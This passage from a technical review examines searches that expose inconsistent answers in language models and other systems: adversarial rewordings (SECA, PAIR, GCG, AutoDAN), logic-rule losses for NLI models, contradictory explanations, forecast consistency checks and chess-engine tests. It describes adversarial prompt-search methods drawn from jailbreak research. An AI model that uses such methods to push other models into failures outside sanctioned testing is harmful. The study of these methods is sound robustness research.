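The searched rate covers only questions that the model first answered faithfully, and it counts a failure only if the rewording passed the equivalence test. The middle column is stricter because the model also gets no credit when the search ends on an invalid rewording. This makes almost no difference on FaithEval, where the model first answered 72% of questions faithfully and the searched rate is 70%. Together these imply a drop of about 50 percentage points, which matches the fall from 72% to 22%.

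FaithEval is unusual, however, because its documents can contain false claims. One says that a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils is not infectious, and the model is supposed to repeat this. If a rewording leads the model to answer from its own knowledge instead, the answer may be true but still count as unfaithful. Answering that the document holds no answer, when it does, also counts as a failure. The 70% therefore shows how easily the wording changes which source GPT-5-mini relies on, or whether it answers at all, not that it has contradictory beliefs about 70% of the subjects. On the datasets with ordinary documents, the rate found by search was about a quarter.

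### What access to the model adds

Searches differ in how much access they have to the tested model. With the model's weights, a program can compute gradients, which estimate how replacing each token (a word or part of a word) would change the probability of the target answer. Some companies let users see the probabilities but not the weights. Any user can see the text of a reply.

Sharma and colleagues compared several searches on the same five open models. Two of them, GCG and AutoDAN, change individual words and came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. GCG uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. The team's version of AutoDAN swaps in synonyms and keeps those that make the target reply more probable. PAIR and SECA have a language model rewrite the whole question. The table gives each method's average success rate over the five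 models.

| Search | Information used | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 10% | 3% | 19% |
| AutoDAN | Probabilities | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| PAIR | Text alone | 15% | 16% | 31% |
| SECA | Probabilities | 32% | 23% | 49% |

GCG had the most detailed access to the models but did worse than PAIR, which used only their replies. Here, how a search produces its candidates evidently matters more than how much access it has to the model.

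Probabilities should help in principle, because they show a change from 2% to 5% even when the reply stays the same. SECA's lead over PAIR is consistent with this, but probabilities can't explain all of it. On the five closed models, where both methods worked from text alone, SECA still succeeded more often, averaging 35% against 27%. This remaining lead may simply come from more attempts. The published settings allow PAIR about 50 per question, while the text-only SECA can try up to 450 rewordings if it writes three for each of its five retained wordings in all 30 rounds. To measure what probabilities add, researchers would have to run the same search on the same model with and without them, using the same number of attempts.

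Text-only search is more practical for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Liang and colleagues point out that the length of this reasoning is unpredictable, so a program cannot easily tell where the answer will appear and which probability to read.

A fifth method succeeded more often than SECA on average, but it adds up to three tokens to the end of the question instead of rewording it. In one example, it added the letter "A" to a question about an earthquake. Llama-3.2-1B treated the letter as the start of a list of options, wrote the rest of the list and chose a wrong one. Sharma's team regard the additions as neutral in meaning but do not consider the method strictly comparable with the others. The method's successes show that a model is sensitive to stray text, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to wording.

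### Why replacing single words works badly

GCG easily finds changes that produce a wrong answer, but most of them also change the question's meaning. Sharma and colleagues measured this on FaithEval with two small models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. A quick-to-compute similarity score kept the altered question close to the original during the search, and the equivalence judge checked the result at the end.

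With the loosest similarity limit, GCG appeared to succeed on every question for both models, but only 7% and 15% of questions had a success that the judge accepted. With the strictest limit, apparent successes fell to 80% and 83%, and accepted ones were 20% and 17%. The spacing of these percentages implies only about 12 to 15 questions per setting, so the exact values are uncertain, but apparent successes far outnumber accepted ones in every setting.

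The algebra question suggests why. Turning the original into the version about doubling p requires changing most of the sentence at once. A program that replaces one token at a time would have to pass through versions that are ungrammatical or ask something else, and a strict requirement to preserve meaning rules those out. The program can then make little more than near-synonym swaps, which seldom change the answer. A language model can avoid the intermediate versions by writing the whole new sentence at once.

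Even some accepted changes look doubtful. In one of the team's examples, GCG changed "total number of shares" to "total number per share" in a question about a company's stock. Llama-3.1-8B then replied that it could not answer.

In the tests by Liang's team, GCG did worse than repeating the original question with no search, succeeding on 6% of questions with Llama-3-3B compared with 48%. This version of GCG started by adding a meaningless string to the question, which made the target answer much less likely, and 300 steps of optimisation did not make up for that. The equivalence checker also rejected about 97% of the resulting prompts. The poor result is therefore partly due to the starting point. Sharma's version altered the question itself, and the requirement to preserve meaning limited it more directly.

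A search that rewrites whole sentences can only choose among the rewordings its proposer generates. *REALISTA* (2026) describes a search over continuous numerical representations of a prompt, which cover many more variations. These representations often convert back into text that is no longer a valid rewording, so the method adds explicit constraints on meaning. With the trained generator of Yu and colleagues, testers don't need to run a new search for each model.

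## How does a search find related questions whose answers conflict?

A search over rewordings is limited to questions that keep the original meaning. A search can cover more questions if it looks for ones that differ in meaning but whose answers must still be consistent with each other.

### What related questions add

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release arrested people on bail. They made ten altered versions of each of 1,560 suspects' records, five more serious and five less serious. A model may reasonably answer these versions differently because the facts change, not just the wording. But a model that refuses bail to a suspect should not grant it to the same suspect with a worse record. GPT-3.5-turbo did this in 78 cases (5%). In one case, it denied bail but would have approved it if the suspect had committed an additional crime.

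When a search rewords questions, a person or a model has to judge whether each rewording keeps the same meaning. In the bail test, the program builds the second record by adding an offence to the first, which guarantees that the second is worse, so a search that uses rules like this needs no equivalence checker.

The number of possible questions also grows quickly. A list of 1,000 sentences gives a million ordered pairs for a rule about two sentences, and a billion ordered triples for a rule about three. Most of these combinations are useless because their sentences are unrelated. A program therefore needs a way to tell which combinations come close to breaking a rule.

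### A score for contradictions

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, devised such a score for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They tested three small neural networks built for the task: ESIM, DAM and cBiLSTM.

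They wrote each rule in the form "if this holds, then that holds". If sentence a contradicts sentence b, for instance, then b contradicts a. A model's answers either break this rule or keep it, which tells a search nothing about whether it is getting closer. The researchers therefore compared the model's probabilities for the two halves of the rule. Their inconsistency loss is

L = max(0, p(if-part) − p(then-part)).

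For the symmetry of contradiction, this becomes

L(a, b) = max(0, p(a contradicts b) − p(b contradicts a)).

One of their examples pairs "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" with "a man is carrying something". DAM gave contradiction a probability of 93% in one order and about 1% in the other, so the loss, which is based on the difference, was 0.92. Swapping the two sentences makes the difference negative and the loss zero, so a program has to score both orders to catch every violation.

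The loss can be positive without a violation. If a model gives contradiction a probability of 90% in one order and 55% in the other, the loss is 0.35, but contradiction is the most likely label both times. The loss can still guide a search because it rises before the model's decision changes. Searches for rewordings use the probability of a wrong answer in a similar way.

Some rules have two conditions, such as "if a entails b, and b entails c, then a entails c". For these, the researchers used the lower of the two probabilities for the if-part. DAM gave a 96% probability that a sentence about a boy drinking from a fountain entails "A male is getting a drink of water", and 93% that this entails "A man is getting a drink of water", so the if-part scored 93%. But the model gave 97% to a label other than entailment for the first and third sentences, so the then-part scored at most 3% and the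 loss was at least 0.9. The second judgment is wrong, because a male may be a boy. The program can calculate the loss without knowing any of the correct labels, but the loss does not show which judgment is wrong.

### How often the rules fail on ordinary sentences

Before searching, Minervini and Riedel counted violations in the training part of SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 human-written sentence pairs. The percentages below cover only cases where the model's answers satisfied the if-part of the rule.

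| Rule | ESIM | DAM | cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence entails itself | 1.0% | 0.1% | 23.8% |
| If a contradicts b, then b contradicts a | 9.8% | 16.7% | 46.2% |
| If a entails b, then b does not contradict a | 3.2% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| If a is neutral to b, then b does not contradict a | 10.1% | 16.3% | 18.9% |

These are average rates, and they are high for models that labelled 81 to 87% of test pairs correctly. The models had also trained on the pairs used to measure these rates, but SNLI presents each pair in one order, so the reversed pairs were mostly new to them. The researchers noticed that violations were often related to sentence length, because the models tended to predict entailment when the first sentence was longer than the second. A model that relies on this shortcut will give different answers when the sentences are swapped.

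### Editing sentences to raise the score

The search starts with sentences from the dataset or from a language model. The program then makes small edits of three kinds:

- It replaces one word.
- It removes a phrase, using a grammatical analysis of the sentence to find where the phrase begins and ends.
- It inserts a phrase from another sentence in the collection.

The program uses the same language model to measure how unexpected each edited sentence is, and discards any that score above a set limit. It keeps the remaining edits that give the highest inconsistency loss. In one case, it changed "A school is hosting an event" to "A dog is hosting an event", which was paired with a sentence about a school's special event. The change raised the loss from 0.01 to 0.63.

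Unlike SECA's equivalence test, the fluency limit allows edits to change a sentence's meaning, because the symmetry rule holds for sentences about dogs as well as schools. The limit is only meant to keep out nonsense, and it does so imperfectly. For example, "A person that is holding" passed, although it seems incomplete.

Minervini and Riedel describe the procedure as especially effective and print examples of what it found, but they do not report how many starting pairs it turned into violations. Without that number, readers cannot calculate how much the editing raised violations of the symmetry rule above the 10 to 46% measured without it.

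The researchers did count errors in a simpler kind of search, which selects existing sentence pairs without editing them. They scored every pair in the SNLI test set, picked those with the highest loss for a given model, and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. On the top 100 pairs for DAM, tested in both orders, DAM was right 47.4% of the time, compared with 86.3% on the full test set. Much of that drop follows from the selection. If a model says that a contradicts b but b does not contradict a, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so accuracy on a set of such pairs cannot exceed 50%.

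The results for the other two models are more informative, because their answers weren't used to choose the pairs. ESIM scored 72.4% on DAM's worst pairs and 87.3% on the full test set, while cBiLSTM scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Some of this difference may come from the unfamiliar order of the reversed sentences, but it suggests that the three models share weaknesses.

The team also retrained each model to lower its loss on contradictions that the search produced during training. DAM's accuracy on its 100 worst pairs rose to 83.3%, and its accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed. The 100 pairs came from a search against the original DAM, so the result does not measure how many contradictions a new search would find in the retrained model.

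### Working backwards from a contradiction

A program that edits sentences has to try many changes that achieve nothing. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) started from a contradiction and searched for an input that would produce it. They tested a model that does the same task as DAM but first writes a sentence explaining its decision. A separate component then chooses the label based on that explanation.

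The method requires a second model that runs the task in reverse. The team trained it to read the first sentence of a pair and an explanation, and to write the second sentence that the explanation belongs to. It recovered the exact original sentence 32.8% of the time. The search then has four steps:

1. The tested model labels an ordinary pair and explains its choice.
2. A program writes statements that contradict this explanation. It may delete the word "not", or move the content into a sentence pattern that goes with another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
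3. The reverse model proposes a new second sentence to match each contradictory statement.
4. The tested model labels and explains the new pair. The program counts a success if the new explanation is identical, word for word, to one of the contradictory statements.

The first sentence of one pair described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model labeled the pair as entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." After the search replaced the second sentence with "The guy is outside", the model's label changed to contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

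From the 9,824 pairs in the SNLI test set, the search produced 1,044 successes. Several new sentences often led to the same two explanations, and removing these duplicates left 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 82 used realistic sentences. One of the unrealistic sentences described a kid "riding a helmet with a helmet on training". Applying 82% to the 540 gives about 443, or 4.5% of the number of test pairs. Because this estimate comes from a sample of 100, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 480.

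The 4.5% is the number of contradictions divided by the number of test pairs, and one pair can yield more than one contradiction, so it is not quite a searched rate. It probably understates what the method can find, because the program ignores a new explanation that contradicts the old one in slightly different words and tries only the contradictions that its fixed patterns can express.

Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictory explanations by hand in three experiments and found none. One experiment used sentences that other researchers had written to expose weaknesses in such models. Someone who ran only these experiments could have concluded that the model's explanations were consistent.

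Unlike a broken symmetry rule, these contradictions have both sides written out by the model. "Snowboarding is done outside" and its denial are general statements, so readers can see the conflict without a rule about labels. The model may have made at least one decision on a faulty basis, or at least one explanation may not describe how it decided. The team describes a model that says a picture contains a dog when asked about animals, but says it contains no dog when asked about huskies. Both explanations could be faithful if the question affects what the model detects in the picture.

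### Rules that link forecasts

More complicated rules can expose contradictions even without a search. Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 sets of forecasting questions. They chose the questions in advance, so the results are average rates. Besides negation and rewording, they used two rules that link different questions.

The first concerns quantities that can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre record cannot get slower, so forecasts of the record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 should never rise. The team scored how far the order of the five forecasts departed from the correct order, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete reversal.

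The second is Bayes' rule, which gives two ways of calculating the probability that two events both happen. Let A be a Republican victory in the 2024 US presidential election and B a Republican win in the popular vote. Then

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. The model gives all four probabilities separately, and the two products should match.

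The table shows how often a violation exceeded 0.2. In the last column, the prompt told GPT-4 to think about the opposite question before answering and to make the two probabilities add up to one.

| Rule | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way quantities | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
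| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every rule except the last, Bayes' rule. The team took this as a sign that more complex checks could keep exposing errors as models improve. But the threshold of 0.2 is much stricter for Bayes' rule than for negation. For negation, a gap counts only if it exceeds 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the team used the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 4 points counts, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

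Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 80% if A happens. The product is 40%. If the model also gives B a probability of 40%, and A a probability of 85% if B happens, the second product is 34%. This 6-point gap counts as a large violation of Bayes' rule, but the same gap would not count as a large violation of the negation rule. The 58.8% may still reflect real difficulty with conditional probabilities, but it does not show that GPT-4 was five times as inconsistent on Bayes' rule as on negation.

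The scale for one-way quantities is more lenient. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts out of five gives a violation of only 0.05, so a model could predict that the record will get slower between 2032 and 2036 and still be well below the threshold.

Some of GPT-3.5-turbo's violations occurred because the model missed the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated question and then gave the probability of the original event. Such answers conflict badly when the probability is far from 50%, but the model's estimate of the event may have been consistent throughout. GPT-4 did not make these mistakes on the team's questions.

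Chance explains part of the rewording result. To reduce its effect, the team asked each question three or six times and used the middle answer. In the repeated-question control described earlier, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers differed by more than 0.2 on about 6% of questions, compared with about 30% when the wording changed. The published control covers only GPT-3.5-turbo, but if chance also produced violations on 6% of GPT-4's questions, it would account for about half of GPT-4's 12.5% violation rate.

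The added prompt reduced GPT-4's large negation violations from 19 to 5 out of 175, but its rewording violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 and its Bayes violations from 30 to 35 out of 51. A prompt that reduces violations of one rule can increase violations of others, although changes of five questions in sets this small could be due to chance. When the team increased the randomness of GPT-4's replies, the same prompt reduced violations of all three rules. Another prompt told the model to begin by restating the question in a short, standard form, which should help with rewordings. At the lower randomness setting, however, GPT-4's rate of rewording violations rose slightly, to 14.4%.

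All these rules assume that a forecast does not influence the event. If people act on a forecast, asking for one can change the event's probability, and two conflicting forecasts could each be right in the circumstances they create. The team notes that its checks do not allow for this.

### Breeding chess positions

Chess has rules that a program can apply to millions of positions. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on several of these rules. When a player has only one legal move, the position's rating should be the same before and after it. Exchanging the white and black set-ups should also leave the rating unchanged from the point of view of the player to move. If Leela recommends a move as the best, the position's rating should stay about the same after that move. Small changes are legitimate here because each move removes some uncertainty, so the team did not treat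 them as failures.

In 400,000 positions from games between strong players, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 after 19.5% of its recommended moves, but by more than 0.5 after only 0.03%. In one of these rare cases, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, Leela gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate.

Leela became more consistent when it examined more continuations before rating a position, but the improvement was less than proportional. Examining eight times as many reduced failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

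The search uses boards without pawns and the rotation rule introduced earlier. A genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random boards and scores each by how much its rating changes when the board is rotated 180°. It then favours the highest-scoring boards, swaps pieces between pairs of them and makes a small random change to each result, such as moving a piece to another square. After 20 generations, it starts again with new random boards, and it stops after examining 50,000 boards.

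As the opening section reported, this search found large rating changes more often than random sampling did, but small ones less often. It found more large changes because the boards with the largest changes have the most descendants. The paper does not explain why it found fewer small ones, but a difference in scoring may be the reason. In the main experiment, the team applied seven changes of orientation to each random board and recorded the largest difference in rating, while the genetic algorithm scored only the 180° rotation. If the random boards in the comparison were also scored on all seven changes, that alone would make small differences more common among them.

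This report does not count the share of boards that fail in such a search as a searched rate, because the search has no original questions to succeed or fail on. It creates its own boards, many of them closely related. A population of 1,000 that runs for the full 20 generations uses 20,000 boards, so the search may involve only a few separate populations, and a hundred failures could be variations on a handful of positions. The count shows that the algorithm can find bad failures efficiently, but not that Leela has a hundred separate weaknesses.

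The search's reported advantage also varies. The paper's figure of up to nine times as many failures comes from the first of three runs. In the second run, the search found about 20 times as many changes above 0.75 as random sampling did. Before their last revision of the paper, in October 2023, Fluri and colleagues gave a figure of up to 40 times, based on rates of 0.4% for the search and 0.01% for random boards.

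These multiples differ so much mainly because random sampling finds so few large failures. On 50,000 boards, a rate of 0.05% is 25 failures and a rate of 0.01% is 5, so a search that finds 200 failures has found 8 times as many as the first and 40 times as many as the second. A few more or fewer failures among the random boards would change the larger multiple considerably. The rates are more informative than the multiples, and large failures stayed below 1% of boards even with the search.

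### Using a model's internals to choose the target

The genetic algorithm needs only Leela's ratings. The human-rights experiment described earlier used the classifier's internals instead. Rewording the most influential fact changed half of the decisions where the classifier had predicted no breach.

Rewording the most influential fact worked better than rewording facts at random, even though Fluri and colleagues made fewer attempts. They tried three rewordings of the most influential fact in each case. For the random test, they chose ten facts from each case and tried three rewordings of each, or 30 in total.

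The team also left very short facts and each case's opening fact, which is almost the same in every document, out of the random test, partly to avoid text that would look unusual to the classifier. They don't mention excluding these facts from the other test. If the classifier sometimes gave the most weight to the opening fact, some decisions in that test may have changed because the fact's standard wording had become unfamiliar.

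The 50% also applies only to the minority of cases where the classifier had predicted no breach. Where it had predicted a breach, rewording the most influential fact changed its decision only 7% of the time. The classifier's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it predicted a breach in about three-quarters of all cases, so the combined rate is roughly 18%. This is still a large effect for rewording one fact, but much smaller than the 50% suggests, and nearly a third of the changes are from breach to no breach.

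### Questioners that follow up on answers

The searches above submit a complete set of questions and then score the answers. A questioner can instead read each answer before deciding what to ask next, as a lawyer does in court. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of cross-examination to detect factual errors by language models.

Fluri and colleagues call the inconsistencies that such questioning finds "soft", in contrast to the hard rules they used themselves. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932 and, a few questions later, that its designer was born in 1920. The two answers break no rule of logic, but one of them is probably wrong. A questioner allowed to follow such leads can find far more inconsistencies than one limited to strict rules, but it will also raise some false alarms.

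*LM vs LM* used questions with known answers, so researchers could check whether the suspicious replies were wrong. Nobody can do that yet for a forecast about 2035. Fluri's team expects that as models improve and clear violations become rarer, testers may have to accept looser checks of this kind and have people or trustworthy models examine what they find.

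## How far does searched inconsistency exceed the typical rate?

A search can find more inconsistency than a fixed test simply because it tries more wordings of each question. Someone who tries five random rewordings will find more violations than someone who tries one. To judge what a search gains by using the model's answers to choose rewordings, we first need to know how many violations the same number of random rewordings would find.

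### What extra tries add

Suppose that each random rewording of question i changes the model's answer with probability qᵢ. The chance that k independent rewordings all leave the answer unchanged is (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over n questions gives the expected worst-of-k rate:

Wₖ = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ].

With one try, this is the average rate. With more tries, it climbs towards the worst-case rate.

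If each try had a 10% chance of flipping the answer to any question, five tries would flip 41% of the answers. Real questions differ in how often they flip, which lowers this figure for the same average rate. For example, if two questions each flip half the time, two tries will flip each of them with probability 75%. If one instead flips 10% of the time and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but two tries flip them with probabilities of 19% and 99%, or 59% on average. The second try adds little for the question that flips 90% of the time, because the first try has usually flipped it already.

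The same holds for any mixture of questions. If q̄ is the average rate, then

q̄ ≤ Wₖ ≤ 1 − (1 − q̄)ᵏ.

The worst-of-k rate reaches the upper limit when all questions are equally likely to flip. It stays at the lower limit when each question either always flips or never does, because extra tries then add no new questions to the count.

The three invented models from the opening section have an average flip rate of 3.25%. The first flips on 5% of rewordings for 15 facts and on 50% for another 5. The second flips on 3.25% of rewordings for every fact, and the third flips on 16.25% for 20 facts.

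| Model | 1 try | 5 tries | 50 tries | Every rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.25% | 8.2% | 18.8% | 20% |
| Second | 3.25% | 15.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
| Third | 3.25% | 11.8% | 20.0% | 20% |

The first and third models look the same by their average and worst-case rates, but their rates differ after five tries per fact. A tester can therefore give some idea of how the flips are spread by reporting the rate after one, five and fifty tries, even without estimating qᵢ for each question.

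### How Hallucination-R1 learns to write difficult rewordings

Yu and colleagues report rates for eight models after one and five rewordings, so their study is the best one to apply the formula to. Their generator, Hallucination-R1, is built on Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. It is instructed to keep the question's meaning exactly the same but make the question confusing, for example with double negatives, nested clauses or archaic language.

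The team trained the generator by reinforcement learning. For each question, it writes a group of rewordings, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the generator from drifting too far from its starting point.

In the first stage, DeepSeek-V3 checks whether each rewording keeps the question's meaning. Rewordings that change it score 0, and those that keep it score 1, plus up to 1 more for being unlike the other valid rewordings in their group. Without this bonus, the generator could score well by copying the question almost word for word.

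The second stage adds the tested model, Qwen2.5-3B, which answers each rewording. Training uses about 7,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, taken from SimpleQuestions, a large set of short factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 compares each new answer with the reference. A clearly wrong answer adds 2 points and a partial match adds 1. A correct answer reduces the whole score to 0, however good the rewording is.

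Suppose the generator writes four rewordings of a question in this stage. The first changes the meaning and scores 0. The second keeps the meaning, but the model answers correctly, so it also scores 0. The other two lead to clearly wrong answers. The more unusual of them scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the other might score 3.5.

Skipping the first stage would slow this down, because an untrained generator changes the meaning so often that many of its rewordings would score 0 whatever the model answered.

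### Errors after one rewording and after five

The table shows the results on SimpleQuestions with the larger generator. It covers only questions the model first answered correctly, and a failure is a valid rewording that gets a wrong answer. The last column is the upper limit from the formula, which assumes all questions are equally fragile.

| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Fail on one rewording | Fail on at least one of five | Prediction for five if equally fragile |
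|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,106 | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2,489 | 34.8% | 71.1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,258 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,413 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 5,437 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |

Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same average inconsistency rate, about 40%, but after five rewordings DeepSeek-V3's rate is 35 percentage points lower. Either figure alone would give an incomplete comparison of the two models.

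Both can be true under the formula. Suppose, as a simplification, that each model never fails on some questions and fails at one fixed rate on the rest, the fragile ones. Qwen2.5-3B's figures then imply that 92% of questions are fragile and that it fails on 44% of their rewordings. For DeepSeek-V3, 51% of questions are fragile, and it fails on 77% of their rewordings. For GPT-5, 30% are fragile, and it fails on about a third of their rewordings. Failure rates could vary across questions in other ways that fit the same figures, but in all of them DeepSeek-V3's failures must be concentrated in about half of the questions.

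The 77% is very high, given that some rewordings change the meaning and so cannot count as failures. On the fragile half of its questions, DeepSeek-V3 seems to fail on nearly every valid rewording, so finding these failures hardly requires a search. The original wording is the exception on these questions, either because it was unusually easy for the model or because the scoring was harsher on answers to the reworded questions.

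GPT-4's errors on the wordings that SECA chose are even more concentrated in certain questions. Liang and colleagues found that the share of questions with at least one error rose only from 29% with one try to 34% with 30. If every question had the same chance of failure, 30 tries would have produced a failure on practically every question. The tries here are repeated answers to one wording, but the formula applies in the same way.

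GPT-5's rates were lower on the other two datasets, rising from 8.3% to 17.6% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and from 6.2% to 14.6% on TruthfulQA. The larger generator made almost no difference for GPT-5 on SimpleQuestions, where the smaller one produced failures on 25.3% of questions after five tries. For Qwen2.5-32B, the larger generator raised the same figure from 56.9% to 71.2%. A search aimed at GPT-5 itself might find more than the 26.0% in the table.

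Starting from correct answers also affects these rates. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on half of all wordings. The question is counted only if the original wording is one of those, and half of its rewordings will then fail. Otherwise the question is excluded, even though the model would have answered some rewordings correctly. The rates therefore measure how stable a model's correct answers are, not how often its wrong answers would change.

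### Where the gap comes from

Yu's team also tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA with rewordings that the generator produced before its training, after the first stage and after both stages. Comparing these helps separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of training. The model had first answered 247 of the questions correctly.

| Generator | Rewordings accepted by the checker | Fail on one | Fail on at least one of five | Failures per accepted rewording |
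|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65% | 34.0% | 73.7% | 53% |
| First stage only | 80% | 39.3% | 75.7% | 49% |
| Both stages | 87% | 55.1% | 87.0% | 63% |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 53 points. Going from one try to five with the untrained generator adds 40 points, and switching to the trained generator adds another 13. If the switch comes first, it adds 21 points and the extra tries add 32. The extra tries, which don't require a search, therefore account for 60 to 75% of the gap.

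Much of the training effect comes from the trained generator writing more valid rewordings. Its one-try advantage falls from 21 points to about 10 in the last column, which uses the approximation from the opening section.

The five-try comparison is uneven for the same reason. The checker would accept about 3.2 of five rewordings from the untrained generator and 4.4 from the trained one, so part of the 13-point difference may again come from the trained generator's extra valid tries.

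Comparing the two trained generators better shows what the model's feedback adds, because only the second stage uses the tested model's answers. By the same approximation, that stage raised failures per accepted rewording from 49% to 63% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but only from 50% to 55% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model whose answers guided the training. The generator may have learned wordings that are difficult for many models, and little that was specific to its target.

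A larger model can write such wordings without being trained for the task. Yu and colleagues gave several untrained models the same instructions and tested their rewordings on Qwen2.5-7B. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewordings, 50.8% of questions failed on one rewording and 84.5% on at least one of five. With the trained generator, the figures were 45.5% and 85.8%. For both writers, 52% of accepted rewordings caused a failure. DeepSeek-V3 also checked the rewordings for equivalence, which may have favoured its own. The result still suggests that feedback from the tested model mainly helped a small generator match a large one.

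The untrained generators were also told to be confusing, so none of these comparisons starts from ordinary wording. The 34% is an average rate for deliberately awkward questions. Neutral rewordings would probably give a lower rate and widen the full gap, but some of the extra gap would be due to the instructions.

### Fine-tuning on difficult rewordings

To make Qwen3-8B more consistent, Yu's team then trained it further on the generator's rewordings of SimpleQuestions training questions, each paired with the correct answer. For the test, they wrote eight rewordings of each question and discarded invalid ones. This time they counted all questions, including those the model first got wrong.

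| | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on an average rewording | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Correct on all valid rewordings | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Correct on at least one | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| Correct on some but not all | 32.3% | 18.5% | 20.5% | 15.0% |

The last row is the difference between the two rows above it. Before the extra training, the model gave both right and wrong answers to almost a third of the SimpleQuestions questions, and afterwards to fewer than a fifth. Among questions that the model got right at least once, the share it got right every time rose from 16% to 48%.

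Some of the gain in consistency came from questions that the model used to answer correctly some of the time and now gets wrong every time. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell by about three percentage points.

The model also improved on rewordings from other sources. With DeepSeek-V3's rewordings, the share of SimpleQuestions questions it answered correctly every time rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, so it had not merely adapted to one generator's style. The team does not report a comparison with a model trained on the original questions or on ordinary rewordings, so we cannot tell how much of the gain required difficult rewordings and how much came from extra training on this kind of question. The team also does not report training a new generator against the improved model.

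Qwen3-8B tends to write near-copies when it rewords a question, but these exposed nearly as much inconsistency in the model as the trained generator's more difficult rewordings. On TruthfulQA, only 5% of Qwen3-8B's rewordings counted as highly diverse, compared with 80% of the trained generator's. The team tested Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning, on eight rewordings of each SimpleQuestions question. It gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to 30% of the questions with its own rewordings and 32% with the trained generator's. The randomness of the model under test was switched off, so the differences in wording caused the mixed answers.

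### The gap in other studies

The studies in the next table measured different things, so its ratios do not rank the models. The first three rows compare the search with a single rewording, which for LLaMA-3.1-8B came from an untrained generator. The next three compare it with up to 30 replies to the original wording. The figures for GPT-4o-mini are averages over 16 subjects.

| Study and model | Comparison figure | After extra tries or a search | Ratio | Budget | Counted over |
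|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 2.6 | 5 rewordings | 5,437 questions first answered correctly |
| Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 1.3 | 5 rewordings | 3,413 questions first answered correctly |
| Yu and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 87.0% | 2.6 | 5 rewordings | 247 questions first answered correctly |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 1.7 | Up to 270 rewordings, then 30 replies | 218 exam questions |
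| Liang and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 3.6 | Up to 270 rewordings, then 30 replies | 218 exam questions |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 1.3% | 27.6% | 21 | Up to 270 rewordings, then 30 replies | 347 exam questions |
| Fluri and colleagues, Leela, changes above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% | 0.6 | 50,000 boards per run | Chess boards |
| Fluri and colleagues, Leela, changes above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% | 4–10 | 50,000 boards per run | Chess boards |
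| Sharma and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Not measured | 24–70% | – | Up to 450 rewordings | Answers first faithful to a document |
| Camburu and colleagues, explanation model | Not measured | 4.5% | – | One new input per prepared contradiction | 9,824 sentence pairs |

The table leaves out the win rates of Cao and colleagues, which are not rates of contradiction.

Yu and colleagues compared different generators with equal numbers of tries, but only up to five. None of the studies in the table compared a search for rewordings with the same number of random rewordings on the same questions. Given how much five random tries found for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 270 random rewordings might find much of what SECA finds. If so, SECA's advantage would be reaching a damaging wording sooner.

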